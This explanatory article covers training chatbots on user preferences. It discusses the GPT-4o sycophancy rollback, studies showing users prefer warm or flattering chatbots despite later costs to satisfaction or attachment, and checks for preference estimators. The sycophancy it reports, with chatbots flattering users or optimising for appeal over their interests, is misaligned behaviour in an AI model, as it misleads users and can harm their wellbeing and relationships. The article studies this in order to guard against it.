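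OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o, but none of its pre-launch checks tested for it. The other tests gave good results, and the expert testers who had doubts were mostly concerned about tone and style. The company finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had seen enough of the model's behavior to change the system prompt, and on Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours.

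*Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (Willison, 2025) quotes OpenAI's first statement, in which the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". OpenAI hasn't published an experiment that removes only the thumbs reward, so its account doesn't show how much of the sycophancy came from that reward. OpenAI also says the signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

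### Immediate preference and later outcomes

People usually choose between answers within minutes, but the effects of a chatbot may take weeks to appear. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 UK adults talk to a chatbot for 5–10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. They made some versions warmer and others colder by adding or subtracting a fixed list of numbers inside a Llama model. The warm versions joked, expressed emotions and claimed to have had experiences, while the cold ones were formal and impersonal.

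After the first conversation, participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the lead had shrunk to 4 points because people gradually tired of the warm versions and came to like the cold ones more. An estimator trained on first impressions would rank the warm versions higher, which is correct, but would overestimate their lasting lead almost threefold. Participants found the warm and cold versions about equally helpful throughout.

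The warm versions also made people sadder when conversations ended and more eager to seek AI companionship in future, each by 6 points out of 100. After four weeks, the warm versions had made no detectable difference to emotional or social health. The researchers estimated that for every 23 users, the warm versions led one additional person to want the chatbot more while liking it less. This pattern is an early warning sign, but it isn't evidence of clinical dependence.

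Moderately warm versions were the most appealing and produced the most attachment, while people liked the warmest version less. A chatbot trained only to maximise appeal might therefore end up with the level of warmth that produces the strongest attachment.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, studied immediate choices and later outcomes in separate groups. In the first study, 500 people briefly discussed a personal problem with sycophantic, neutral and challenging versions of GPT-4o, then picked one to continue with. 54.6% chose the sycophantic version, compared with the 33% expected if people had picked at random. Those who chose it were especially likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

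In the second study, 1,364 people used one of the three versions or none for three weeks. During that time, people using the sycophantic version rated their satisfaction with real-life social interactions at an average of 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those using the neutral version. The difference is small, the measure was exploratory, and the two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people. The researchers chose topics where uncritical support could be harmful, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship, so the effect may be smaller in ordinary use.

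The two trials suggest different follow-up measures. In the four-week trial, asking people to rate the chatbot again later would have shown that its appeal faded. In the three-week trial, people kept rating the sycophantic version as more helpful and understanding than the neutral one, so later ratings would not have revealed the problem. The researchers found it only by asking about people's lives away from the chatbot.

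Using a chatbot can also change the preferences that an estimator learns from. In two experiments in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), people who had just shared their emotions with an AI were more likely to choose an AI over a human next time. They made that choice immediately after the conversation, so the effect may be brief. In the four-week trial, a single conversation with a warm version had no detectable effect on interest in AI companionship a month later, but daily conversations did affect it. If a company keeps retraining its estimator on regular users' choices, the estimator may therefore learn preferences that the chatbot helped to create.

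### The case for using an estimator

Developers still have reason to consider what users like, because they need some way to decide which answers are better, and without users' judgments they would rely on the tastes of staff or paid annotators. The PRISM-X participants preferred the fine-tuned models in blind tests, and the trait that best predicted their ratings was specificity, which few people would want to remove. They also rated methods that learn from judgments users give deliberately as more acceptable (74 out of 100) than methods that infer tastes from sources such as chat history or demographics (53).

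Training on real conversations can also improve a chatbot. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) at Meta trained two versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on requests from WildChat. They trained one on answers rewritten to address users' complaints. For the other, they generated 64 answers to each request, scored them with a reward model given a summary of the user's preferences, and trained Llama to prefer the highest-scoring answer to the lowest. Ten people each judged 50 answers, and they preferred the two trained versions to the original Llama 72.6% and 74.0% of the time.

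Most of that improvement may be general rather than due to the user summaries. The human judges didn't compare the second version with one trained on the same reward model without the summaries, but OpenAI's o3 compared both with ChatGPT's original answers. The version trained with summaries won 51.3% of the time, the one trained without them won 47.9%, and the original Llama won 32.5%. By this measure, adding the summaries produced less than a fifth of the gain over the original Llama.

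Learning from users' complaints also depended on removing bad data, because some feedback was harmful or contradicted the user's own earlier requests. In the o3 comparisons, training on rewritten answers added 23.4 points when Jin and colleagues used reward models to filter out poor examples, but only 2.5 points without the filter.

The risk also depends on how strongly a system optimizes for the score. Picking the better of two drafts gives the estimator's errors less influence than training a chatbot on its scores for thousands of steps. A small set of candidates may also provide most of the benefit. In simulations by Fradkin and colleagues, a router with information about the user's tastes gained 0.59 logits by choosing among five models' answers and 0.81 with ten. Adding nine more answers from Gemini raised the gain only to 0.96. The choice model both selected and scored the answers here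 too, so the real gains from larger sets could be smaller.

### Checks before relying on the score

The first check is to show people the answers the estimator selects, because it is most likely to overrate those. The rail company could pair each selected draft with a random draft for the same request, hide which is which, and let users reject both. It could then compare the observed win rate with the predicted one. If the true win rate is 68%, about 60 independent votes are usually enough to distinguish it from chance, but a win rate of 55% requires about 800. To claim that personalisation helped, the company also needs to compare the selected draft with the pooled estimator's choice and with a draft selected for another user.

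Next, the company should find out which features raise the score. It can measure which ones become more common as it selects from more drafts or trains for longer, then edit one feature at a time to see how the score changes. For example, it could replace a working refund link with a dead one, add a compliment, or repeat a paragraph in different words. If the dead link doesn't lower the score, the company should check links separately before showing an answer. A language model can check for subtler traits such as flattery, as GPT-5.4 did in PRISM-X. Its scores were highly consistent when repeated, but consistent scores can still be wrong, so people should check a sample.

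Measuring some effects requires a longer trial. The company could randomly assign users to the old or new chatbot for several weeks and record whether they received the refund or had to contact staff again about the same problem. For a chatbot that gives personal advice, the company would need to ask users about their relationships and wellbeing as well as their opinion of the chatbot. Detecting an effect as small as the one on social satisfaction in the three-week trial takes about 400 people in each group.

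The company should decide before testing which results would stop a launch. After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI committed to blocking launches over problems such as unreliability or a troubling change in personality, even when user trials look good.
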